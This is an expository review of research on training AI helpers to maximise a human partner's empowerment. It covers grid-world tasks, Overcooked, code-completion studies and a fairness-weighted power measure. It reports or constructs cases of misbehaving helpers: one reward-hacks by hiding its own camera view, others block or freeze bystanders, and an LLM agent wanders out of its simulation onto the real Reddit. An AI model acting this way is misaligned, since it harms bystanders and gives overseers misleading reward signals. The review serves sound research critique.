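In Franzmeyer and colleagues' door task, a closed door on a grid separates the partner from her goal. The helper opens the door by operating a switch and has to stay there for her to pass. The helper learned to do this without being given her goal or rewarded when she reached it. The task resembles experiments in which apes opened doors for others.

Holding the switch lets the partner reach another room and takes nothing away from her. The helper also gives up no reward by holding it, since it is rewarded only for how much choice she has. The task shows that a helper can discover a useful action that it wasn't specifically rewarded for. It can't show whether the helper would open the door only when she needed it, because opening the door gives her the same number of extra reachable states even if she wants to stay where she is.

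The dead-end task puts these two considerations in conflict. The partner's goal lies in a dead end, where she has fewer places to go. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper kept her options open by blocking her way to the goal.

A rough calculation shows why both settings matter. With a horizon of three steps, a partner in the open can end up in any of 25 cells if she is allowed to wait. At the end of a corridor one cell wide, she can end up in only four. If the horizon is long enough for her to leave the corridor and cross the rest of the grid, the difference shrinks or disappears.

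The discount factor determines how much this difference counts over time. If she would stay at her goal, her reduced choice would lower the helper's reward at every later step. A loss of 21 cells per step adds up to 210 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 2,100 with a discount factor of 0.99. Blocking the entrance may also lower the helper's reward now, because the helper occupies a cell she could otherwise step into. A low discount factor gives that immediate loss more weight relative to the later one.

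Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the failure depends on these settings and that their objective doesn't guarantee an improvement in the partner's own reward. Other settings let her through, but the objective doesn't determine which settings to use. A researcher who adjusts the horizon until the partner reaches her goal has used knowledge of that goal, even though the helper never receives it. If the partner's goals were unknown, the researcher would have to choose the horizon in advance, without knowing whether it would suit her. Assistance via Empowerment, which Franzmeyer and colleagues used as a baseline with several horizons, also requires choosing a horizon.

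### Foraging and tag

The other two environments are harder because the helper has to coordinate its movements with agents that are also moving. In the foraging task, two agents have to stand next to an apple and grab it together, so the partner can't collect it alone. In tag, adversaries chase the partner, and the helper can protect it by getting in their way.

The most informative baseline was a helper explicitly trained to cooperate. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that helpers rewarded for increasing a partner's choices performed about as well as this baseline, and sometimes better. This is stronger evidence than success in the door task because the comparison measures how much performance a helper loses by not having the partner's reward.

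A helper rewarded for the partner's success already has the right objective, so where it did worse than a helper rewarded for her choice, it probably failed to learn how to achieve that objective. In tag, for instance, a reward that changes only when an adversary catches the partner gives little guidance between catches. Choice can change at every step, so it may be easier to learn from. The result therefore suggests that choice can be a good training signal, but not that it describes the partner's interests better than her own reward does.

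The formula for immediate choice plausibly explains why the helper protects its partner in tag. When an adversary is close, the partner has to run away from it, so her next action is predictable. If the helper keeps the adversary at a distance, she can move in several directions without getting caught, and the entropy of her next action rises. But entropy doesn't distinguish between a partner who is predictable because she is in danger and one who is predictable because she knows what she wants, as in the two-door example.

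Foraging fits this explanation less well. A partner who stands next to an apple with a helper in position should grab it almost every time, so her immediate choice is low just when help is most useful. A helper trained on that estimate would have to increase her choice enough at other moments to make up for this.

### Later versions of the idea

Later researchers have reused parts of the method without repeating the original experiments. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained helpers on discrete choice, entropic choice, an estimate of effective empowerment and the variance measure from *AvE*. Their grids include a bystander whom the helper isn't meant to help. They note that the helper in Franzmeyer and colleagues' environments could only move around. In some of the new grids the helper can push and pull boxes, and in others it has no body and can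 move any box.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, all four objectives increased the partner's influence or choice and reduced the bystander's. This supports the claim that a reward for choice can teach a helper to widen its partner's options in a new environment. Yang and colleagues also criticise the choice measures' assumption that only the partner's actions affect which states she can reach. A bystander who wanders into a corridor can change where she ends up, much as the gusts did, and conditioning on the helper's actions doesn't remove that effect.

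Yang and colleagues' version leaves out the observation, however. They assume that the partner acts at random and simulate where she could go, because the helper doesn't know her policy. The helper therefore gains nothing by making her indecisive, since the calculation already treats her as completely undecided. The same assumption would make immediate choice, an estimate they didn't test, useless, because the entropy of her next action would be the same in every state where she had the same actions available.

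*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) returns to empowerment. Its "altruistic" agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for one specified partner, assuming that every other agent, including the partner, does nothing in the meantime. This choice doesn't depend on the partner's habits, so the agent has no incentive to make her hesitate, but it also can't learn from watching her which options she would use.

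## Does empowering people work outside small grids?

A partner with five possible actions has 3,125 possible action sequences over five steps and almost 9.8 million over ten. An exact calculation of her empowerment must include every sequence, which a computer can manage for a small grid. In a larger environment, the helper may have no simulator to predict the outcomes, and there may be too many possible states to list. *AvE* reduced the computation by simulating a random sample of sequences, but a sample covers a smaller share of the possible outcomes as the environment grows.

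*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), a 2024 method. ESR estimates the partner's influence from recorded experience, so the helper doesn't need a simulator.

### Estimating influence from experience

ESR uses effective empowerment, which at a state s is the mutual information I(A; S⁺ | s) under the partner's usual behaviour, where A is her next action and S⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. A discount factor sets the average delay, which is about ten steps at a value of 0.9. The helper tries to maximise total empowerment over time, so it is rewarded for bringing its partner to places where she will have influence later. A version that tried to maximise only the immediate gain did far worse.

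The helper's reward compares two predictions about the future, one that takes the partner's action into account and one that doesn't:

influence = log₂ [P(future | state, both agents' actions) ÷ P(future | state, helper's action)]

Suppose the partner is in a hall and is equally likely to step towards the kitchen or the bedroom. 80% of the time, she ends up in the room she stepped towards. If she steps towards the kitchen and arrives there, her action raised the probability of that outcome from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives a value of log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68 bits. If she ends up in the bedroom instead, the value is log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.32 bits. The average is 0.28 bits. If both doors were locked, her step would not affect where she ended up, and the average would be 0.

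ESR estimates this ratio with neural networks that produce three representations, which are lists of numbers. One is for the current state and both agents' actions, one is for the state and the helper's action alone, and one is for a possible future state. The networks learn by picking which state in a batch of later states from recorded episodes followed a given situation. After enough training, how closely the representations of a situation and a future match shows how much more likely that future is than usual. Subtracting the match score without the partner's action from the score with it gives the log ratio, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best. The helper only has to recognise the right future, which is much easier than generating it when a state is an image.

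A partner with completely fixed habits has no effective empowerment, but this is less of a problem if her goal changes between episodes. An observer who doesn't know her goal can't predict her first step, and that step reveals something about where she will end up. Once her direction is clear, her later steps are predictable and reveal little more.

The method requires the helper to see its partner's actions, which may be hard when the partner is a real person. The helper also learns by trial and error while working with its partner, so it would give a lot of poor help before it became useful, unless it could first practise with a simulated partner.

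### A link to the partner's goals

The researchers also proved a connection between effective empowerment and the reward the partner receives. For a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

Effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the partner's average reward. The average covers all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly she favours better actions, and at 0 she chooses at random. If β equals e (about 2.718), an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and 0.09 guarantees at least 0.3.

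The theorem gives only a lower bound, so a partner's average reward can fall even as her empowerment rises. For example, a helper could raise her effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09 while her average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.5, without violating the bound. Because the bound concerns an average, it also guarantees nothing for a partner with one particular goal.

The proof assumes that the two agents could eventually reach every state and that the partner is equally likely to have any distribution of reward among the states. The second assumption is less realistic. Under it, a cook is as likely to want an onion on the floor as a finished soup. A helper could also reasonably give someone ten light switches instead of four buttons that open doors, since she would be as likely to want a particular pattern of lights as a particular room. The researchers note that other distributions of goals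 would generally need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, so the helper would again need some knowledge of goals.

The theorem also assumes that the partner's choices reflect what her actions really do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface rewired so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, such as a kitchen button that always takes the person to the bathroom. Her choice would still determine where she went, and an observer could still work out what she wanted, so the mutual information would be as high as with correct wiring. The theorem assumes the partner would know about the rewiring and press a different button, but a real person might not.

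### More blocks and a shared kitchen

ESR was first tested on the block grid from *AvE*, where a helper moves blocks out of a partner's way, in versions with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, although ESR took longer to learn. On the harder versions, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Two helpers that inferred the partner's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version, even though one had a model of how the environment worked.

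The next experiment used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. The helper's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. It picked up ingredients and cooked them, while the helper moved ingredients and dishes around. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
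| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest reward in every layout. The random helper is the best comparison, because the other two methods did little or no better than it did. ESR's advantage over the random helper ranged from 21% to 40%, much smaller than its advantage over AvE in the Cramped Room, where the AvE helper probably got in its partner's way. The experiment had no helper that knew the partner's goal and no trials in which the partner cooked alone, so the results don't show how much of the possible benefit ESR achieved.

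In one episode, the ESR helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full and filling it might have produced a meal sooner. The researchers interpret this as following the partner's lead. This behavior fits the objective, since adding to the pot the partner has chosen makes that choice matter more.

These results show that learned estimates can work where random simulation fails. However, an Overcooked kitchen is still a small game with few possible actions, and no real people took part.

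### Completing the predictable parts of a program

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by largely the same researchers, applies effective empowerment to programming assistants. These assistants suggest the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and continues typing. A long suggestion may begin well and then make a decision the programmer would have made differently. The researchers' method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable part and stop before the decision.

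Training starts from finished programs. Empower picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely the text after that point is. The model processes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of one. Empower selects the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | code so far) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The helper then learns to produce that continuation and stop. The model that judges the probabilities sees only the code so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve.

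Suppose a program has a list called `scores`, and the programmer has just typed `for i in`. The finished program checks which scores are above 50. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and some rows combine several tokens.

| Next piece of code | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `len(` | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
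| `scores` | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `)):` | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| `if` | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.48 |
| `scores[i] >` | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2.48 |
| `50` | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.81 |

With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%, so the helper learns to finish the first line and leave the next one to the programmer. With η = 4, the probability only has to exceed about 6%, so the helper also writes `if scores[i] >` and stops before the number. The experiments used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones, so the people worked with a much less cautious helper.

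The rule limits the total uncertainty of the continuation rather than detecting decisions directly. This total grows even when every token is nearly certain. If each token had a probability of 99%, a threshold of 0.32 would end the suggestion after 22 tokens, even if the programmer had nothing to decide there.

### Simulated programmers

In the simulated experiments, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It judged each suggestion and added up to 10 tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The researchers compared Empower with helpers trained on continuations of a fixed or random length, and with untrained models. The table shows the share of problems solved.

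| Helper's model | Simulated programmer | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Best of all the other helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
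| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

The abstract reports that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results don't support calling this an average. The gains over training on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. The abstract's figure is close to the largest single gain, which was for Llama-3.1-8B helping Llama-3.3-70B.

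That baseline was also weak. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, training on the next 20 tokens made all three helpers worse than leaving them untrained. Empower still came first in all six rows, beating the best alternative in each by 10% to 151%, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it can't show whether any of these helpers was better than having no helper.

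A high acceptance rate was a poor sign of useful help. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B limited to 10 tokens and 32% of those from the Empower version, but it solved far more problems with Empower. The researchers therefore also used a score that accounts for effort. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999 raised to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 would score about 0.86. Empower had the highest average on this measure too.

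In the simulation, Empower had one advantage that it wouldn't have with an unfamiliar programmer. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, so the helper learned what was predictable for that particular partner.

### Eighteen real programmers

A study with 18 people tested whether the approach also worked with human partners. Each person attempted one of two short Python problems, such as simulating a player who moves around a grid with lava squares. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two helpers, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both helpers used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no such training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

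| Measure | Empower | Untrained helper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not significant. Participants seem to have liked the Empower helper mainly because it interrupted less. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long.

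Its acceptance rate was 31% higher, a difference of only 1.9 percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But they came from 18 people, whose habits each affect many suggestions, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. Both rates were low for this kind of tool. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports acceptance rates of about 30% for JetBrains' cloud-based completion and 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022, though differences in tasks and interfaces make a direct comparison difficult.

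People deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, and 17 of the 18 said they had to delete its work less often. Its shorter suggestions probably account for some of this reduction. Comparing Empower with a helper trained to make equally short and infrequent suggestions at arbitrary points would have shown how much the choice of stopping point mattered. The study is evidence about which helper people liked, but it can't tell us which made them more capable because it doesn't report whether participants solved more of the problem or finished sooner.

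### Is predictability a good substitute for empowerment?

The argument for Empower is that a programmer has little influence while writing predictable code. If everyone would write the same next token, her choice of token carries almost no information about the later text, because the mutual information between the two can't exceed the token's entropy. Empower roughly estimates this entropy from the probability a language model gives the token she actually wrote. When the estimate is low, the helper writes the text for her, so she reaches the next decision sooner.

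This method identifies text that is not empowering to write. It doesn't measure what the user can do after accepting a suggestion, which a helper would need to know to maximise her empowerment. The researchers assume that reaching decisions sooner gives her more influence. This seems plausible for routine code but is harder to defend when a typical choice has important consequences. For example, if most programs keep customer records indefinitely, a model may predict that setting with high confidence and fill it in for someone who should have stopped to consider it.

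Unpredictable text can also be unimportant. A programmer might call a variable `total`, `result` or `answer` with equal probability, and the program would work the same with any of them. Mutual information doesn't distinguish this choice from one between two algorithms, because the program's later state contains the name she chose. Empower may therefore stop to let her choose a name and keep writing through a decision that matters.

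The estimate depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3 million interactions with code-completion tools. In 61% of cases, people edited a suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote something very similar. The models had often assigned high probability to wrong details, and a threshold on predictability can't catch such errors.

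Zhu and colleagues train a helper to leave a blank at an uncertain point and continue with the code after it. In the example above, it could write the whole `if` line with a gap for the number. By their analysis, if correcting a wrong guess takes four times as much effort as filling a blank, a blank is better whenever the model's confidence is below 75%. They argue that no fixed threshold would suit real use because the effort varies with the situation, so they train the model on a reward based on editing effort. This reduced expected editing effort by 19% to 50% across the models they tested. The method has a similar purpose to Empower but doesn't use empowerment, which suggests that a helper can learn to leave decisions to people without an empowerment objective.

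### Measuring a language agent's own influence

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) studied whether effective empowerment is related to success in text-based tasks. They measured the agent's own empowerment, not a partner's. Their method, EELMA, first converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, so that two descriptions of the same situation don't count as different states. It then compares predictions with and without the agent's action, as ESR does.

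Song and colleagues could calculate effective empowerment directly in text versions of a grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and EELMA's estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order. Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and performance fell too.

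The connection between empowerment and reward was less consistent in more realistic tasks. On WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which newer models have since replaced. Empowerment and reward were strongly correlated on three of the four sites. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents could find the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices. Across all four sites, the rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Measures that only counted how varied the agents' behaviour was had a lower correlation with reward.

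Qwen2.5-32B had higher empowerment on the Reddit-like site than its poor performance would suggest. In 40% of its attempts, it left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where its actions led to many different pages that were useless for the task. In a customer-service test about retail orders, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Each model succeeded in only 3% to 7% of those tasks.

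These failures matter for helpers because the same kind of estimate could be used to reward a helper for increasing a partner's influence. If a confusing interface gave the partner a different error message for each action she tried, her actions would carry a lot of information about what she saw next. A helper might then have no reason to fix the interface.

One remedy is to measure whether people get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* bases its measure of power on this, but leaves large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion study. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a simpler check that a company could run on records of people using its system. It compares how often people who pursue a goal achieve it with how often the same result would come about by chance. For a programming assistant, this could mean comparing how often programs pass the tests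 they were written to pass with how often programs written for other purposes pass the same tests. Evaluating the helper this way would require a record of each person's goal, but the helper could still work without knowing it.

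## When does raising someone's empowerment do harm?

A helper can measure its partner's influence correctly and still work against her, because people often want things that leave them with fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family choosing to have a child. Parents have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct their decision to have a child for that reason.

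Suppose a couple can choose from 16 holidays each year, which gives them 4 bits of empowerment, but could choose from only 4 if they had a baby, which would give them 2 bits. A helper that adds up their empowerment over time would lose 2 bits for every year after the birth, or 20 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.9 per year. Under Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, the option of having a child adds at most 1 bit a year, and only until the couple use it. The helper therefore scores highest if the couple always have the option of having a child but never use it.

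Whether the objective favours the birth also depends on what the state description includes. If it covered everything parents do with a child as well as their holidays, the birth might add more outcomes than it removed, and the same objective would favour it. Either way, the helper has not considered whether the couple want a child.

The copilot that hovered instead of landing and the helper that kept its partner out of a dead end show the same conflict in simpler settings. The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward doesn't rule out this conflict, because it guarantees nothing about any single goal.

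### Scoring well by seeing less

A helper may also be able to raise its score without changing anything for its partner. ESR, the learned method from the previous section, assumes that both agents observe the same state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a helper able to restrict the information in its own observations could engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

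The paper doesn't give a case, but we can construct one. Suppose exactly one of two rooms is lit, each equally often, and the partner always goes to the lit room. A helper that sees the lights can predict where she will go. It learns nothing more from her action about where she will end up, so her measured influence is 0 bits. If the helper turns its camera away from the lights, it can no longer predict her action, and it learns from that action which room she will be in. Her measured influence rises to 1 bit, although her behavior hasn't changed.

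A designer could prevent this by computing the reward from sensors that the helper can't move or cover. The helper could still work from its own camera.

### What a bystander can lose

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also raises the question of whose empowerment a helper should increase, but its experiments involve only one person to help. A helper can also affect bystanders, whom it isn't meant to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the bystander study mentioned earlier, describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Her colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work, even though the assistant's objective doesn't involve them.

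Yang and colleagues measure the harm as

bystander's loss = her empowerment with a reference helper − her empowerment with the trained helper

Both terms are totals over an episode, with later steps discounted. In the experiments, the reference helper acts at random. If the loss is above zero, the trained helper has disempowered the bystander.

Researchers had already proposed penalising side effects, for example by checking which states an agent can still reach. That check can miss a loss of control. If a helper opens and closes a bystander's door at times that suit its partner, the bystander may still get into both rooms over a day, but she no longer controls when.

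A theorem gives a condition under which a helper must disempower a bystander. It concerns actions that raise the partner's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference helper would achieve. The trained helper has to choose such actions more often than the reference helper does, and the bystander's losses from them have to exceed anything she gains in other ways:

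η × δ > ε

Here η is the discounted number of extra harmful actions, δ is the least empowerment the bystander loses from each one, and ε is the most she could gain elsewhere. If η is 10, δ is 0.3 bits and ε is 2 bits, she ends up at least 1 bit worse off.

This is nearly true by definition, since a person whose losses exceed her gains has a net loss. The proof doesn't depend on the partner's benefit, but that benefit gives the helper a reason to choose the harmful actions. This can happen at a bottleneck, where closing a passage gives the partner more influence and leaves the bystander with fewer places to go. Experiments are needed to determine how often training leads a helper to do this.

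### Three agents on a small grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of environments in which a partner, a bystander and a helper share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The partner and the bystander are route-planning programs that don't change their behaviour in response to what the helper does. Each earns a point for reaching its goal cell, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. An episode lasts 50 steps.

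The helper comes in four versions. The first has a body and can only push boxes next to it, and the second can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid, and the fourth can also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

Yang and colleagues trained helpers on two objectives. Empowerment maximisation rewards the helper according to the partner's effective empowerment over a horizon of three steps, estimated from simulations in which everyone moves at random. The other objective, which they call goal inference, rewards the helper for getting the partner to her goal. According to their appendix, the helper trained this way can see that goal, so any harm it does to the bystander can't come from guessing the goal wrong.

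They generated 100 layouts for each version of the helper, 400 in all, and counted those in which the bystander lost empowerment. (The caption of their table says "user", but the text makes clear that it means the bystander.)

| What the helper can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
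| Move any box | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The figures after ± are standard errors in percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude from the range of 27% to 96% that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. The rates near 50% are weak evidence for this, because the definition counts any loss of influence, however small. A trained helper that affected the bystander no differently from a random one would, by chance, leave the bystander with slightly less influence than the random one did in about half the layouts, and four of the eight rates are within two standard errors of 50%. The table also doesn't show how much influence the bystanders lost.

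The layouts aren't typical of shared spaces either. The program that generates them looks for a cell where the partner can be trapped and puts boxes beside her, so she always starts out needing help. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a real assistant would harm someone.

The choice of objective matters more when a helper can do more. The differences between the two objectives are highly significant for the two helpers without bodies, which can do more, but for the two with bodies they are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.39 and p = 0.47).

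Helpers with more ability sometimes did less harm. Among empowerment-maximising helpers, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when the helper could move any box instead of only those beside it. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a helper has more ways to increase the partner's options, so it less often chooses one that happens to hurt the bystander.

### Blocking, omission and freezing

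To see how the losses arose, Yang and colleagues watched episodes from the layouts with the greatest disempowerment. In one episode, a helper that could only push boxes moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal until the end while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference, probably because a helper working towards its partner's goal has less reason to stop somewhere irrelevant to that goal.

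A helper that could also pull boxes sometimes rearranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the partner came that way. The result varied a lot between training runs, so the helper did not learn this reliably.

In another layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. A helper that could move any box did not move that one. The partner's goal never appears in the bystander's cell, so freeing the bystander brings the helper no benefit. Goal inference led to a larger loss here than empowerment maximisation, which still gives the corner some value as a place the partner could go.

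Whether this omission counts as harm is debatable. The trapped bystander is no worse off than she would have been with no helper. She counts as disempowered because a helper that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let her out. Adding a comparison with a helper that does nothing would distinguish the people a helper harms from those it only fails to rescue.

Freezing the bystander is harder to excuse. Under goal inference, the helper repeatedly froze her when she tried to move near the partner, and she lost empowerment in 96 of the 100 layouts. According to Yang and colleagues, the helper does this because a moving bystander interferes with progress towards the partner's goal. If the bystander steps into the partner's path, the partner arrives later and the helper receives less reward, but the helper loses no reward for freezing her.

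They think the empowerment-maximising helper froze the bystander less because its simulations already include her moving at random, so it has less to gain by stopping her. They didn't test this. If they are right, a crude prediction protected her rather than any concern for her in the objective. The freeze lasts three steps, the same as the horizon, so a helper that predicted the freeze's effects accurately might discover that a frozen bystander can't get in the partner's way.

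### Adding the two people together

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where an agent must pick up a key before entering its goal. A helper that maximised only the partner's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This share is far higher than in the main test, so these layouts seem to put the two people in conflict unusually often.

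The joint objective gave the bystander more empowerment than the partner-only objective did in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached her goals more often under the joint objective, and the partner reached hers less often (p < 0.001 for both). Yang and colleagues describe the partner's loss as significant but don't give its size. In the one layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with a random helper.

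Someone who buys a personal assistant may not accept this tradeoff, though the people around her might. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and say that no fact determines what the weights should be. The helper also needs to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

A helper that maximises a plain sum of empowerment can also harm a bystander to benefit its partner. Suppose the partner and the bystander each have 1 bit of empowerment. Taking away the bystander's only choice and giving the partner 1,024 options would raise the total from 2 bits to 10, so the helper would do it.

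### Protecting a person's last choice

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that excludes this trade. It replaces empowerment with the measure of power introduced earlier, which depends on how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals. It then combines everyone's power, giving more weight to those who have little. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives slightly revised formulas from explicit requirements.

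| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for goal g | C(g) = 1 once g is achieved, otherwise γ × expected C(g) one step later | The chance that she achieves g if she tries, reduced for delay |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ | How many goals she can reliably achieve, in bits |
| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | A total over people that depends most on the least powerful |
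| Long-term power | L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵏ 2^(−ηPₖ))^ρ] | A total over future steps k, averaged over what might happen |
| Chance of choosing action a | proportional to 2^(βQ(a)) | Q(a) is the long-term power the helper expects after a |

The discount factor γ can differ between the person and the helper. The parameter η gives periods of low power more weight than periods of high power, and ρ similarly gives more weight to unlucky outcomes.

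One requirement behind the formula for P is that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. This rule comes from the economics of inequality. The number ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality, and Heitzig and Potham (2025) set it to 1. The table applies the formula to a partner and a bystander.

| Situation | Bystander | Partner | Sum of bits | P |
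|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has two options | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| Bystander loses her choice, partner gets 1,024 options | 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 | −0.001 |
| Partner gets four options, bystander keeps two | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 | 0.42 |
| They share the same gain equally | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 3 | 0.5 |

Taking away the bystander's choice lowers P no matter how many options the partner gains. While the bystander has 0 bits, P can't rise above its starting value of 0. The last two rows have the same sum, but P is higher in the row where the two people share the gain.

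The protection is much weaker for people who already have many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one option from someone who has many can be justified by giving two to another person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many. For example, if the bystander and the partner each have 100 options, a helper can take one from the bystander as long as the partner gets at least two.

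The protection also weakens as the number of people grows. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for the loss of one person's last choice, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds for only one other person. With two others, P would rise from −0.58 to −0.32 if a helper took away a bystander's last choice and gave each of the other two people eight options.

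ξ must be about 10 to protect one person against the combined interests of 1,000 others, and about 20 to protect one person against a million. At such values, P depends almost entirely on the person with the least power, so a helper would do very little for its own partner unless she were that person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights.

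The comparison between people also depends on how the designer lists their goals. Suppose two people can each enter either of two rooms, and each room has four chairs. If the designer counts sitting in each chair as a separate goal for the first person, but counts only entering each room for the second, the first has 3 bits of power and the second has 1. The helper would then favour the second person, although their situations are the same. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests avoiding this kind of distortion by treating every possible state as a goal. That removes the designer's arbitrary list, but the result still depends on how finely the helper's model divides up the world.

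Finally, the helper maximises only softly. With β = 5, an action expected to give one more bit of long-term power than the alternative is 32 times as likely to be chosen, but the helper can still choose the alternative. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and a helper that fully maximised it might sacrifice those aspects. The drawback of soft maximisation is that even when the measure ranks the actions correctly, the helper sometimes chooses the worse one.

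### One simulation and many predictions

The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a simulated person is on a grid with a locked door between her and her goal. The helper doesn't know her goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way.

This shows that a helper can learn several steps of useful behaviour from the measure. But the person is shut in, as in the tasks that suit empowerment, and almost any goal requires letting her out. The experiment included only one person, so the aversion to inequality had no effect on the result. It also didn't compare the helper with one that maximised empowerment.

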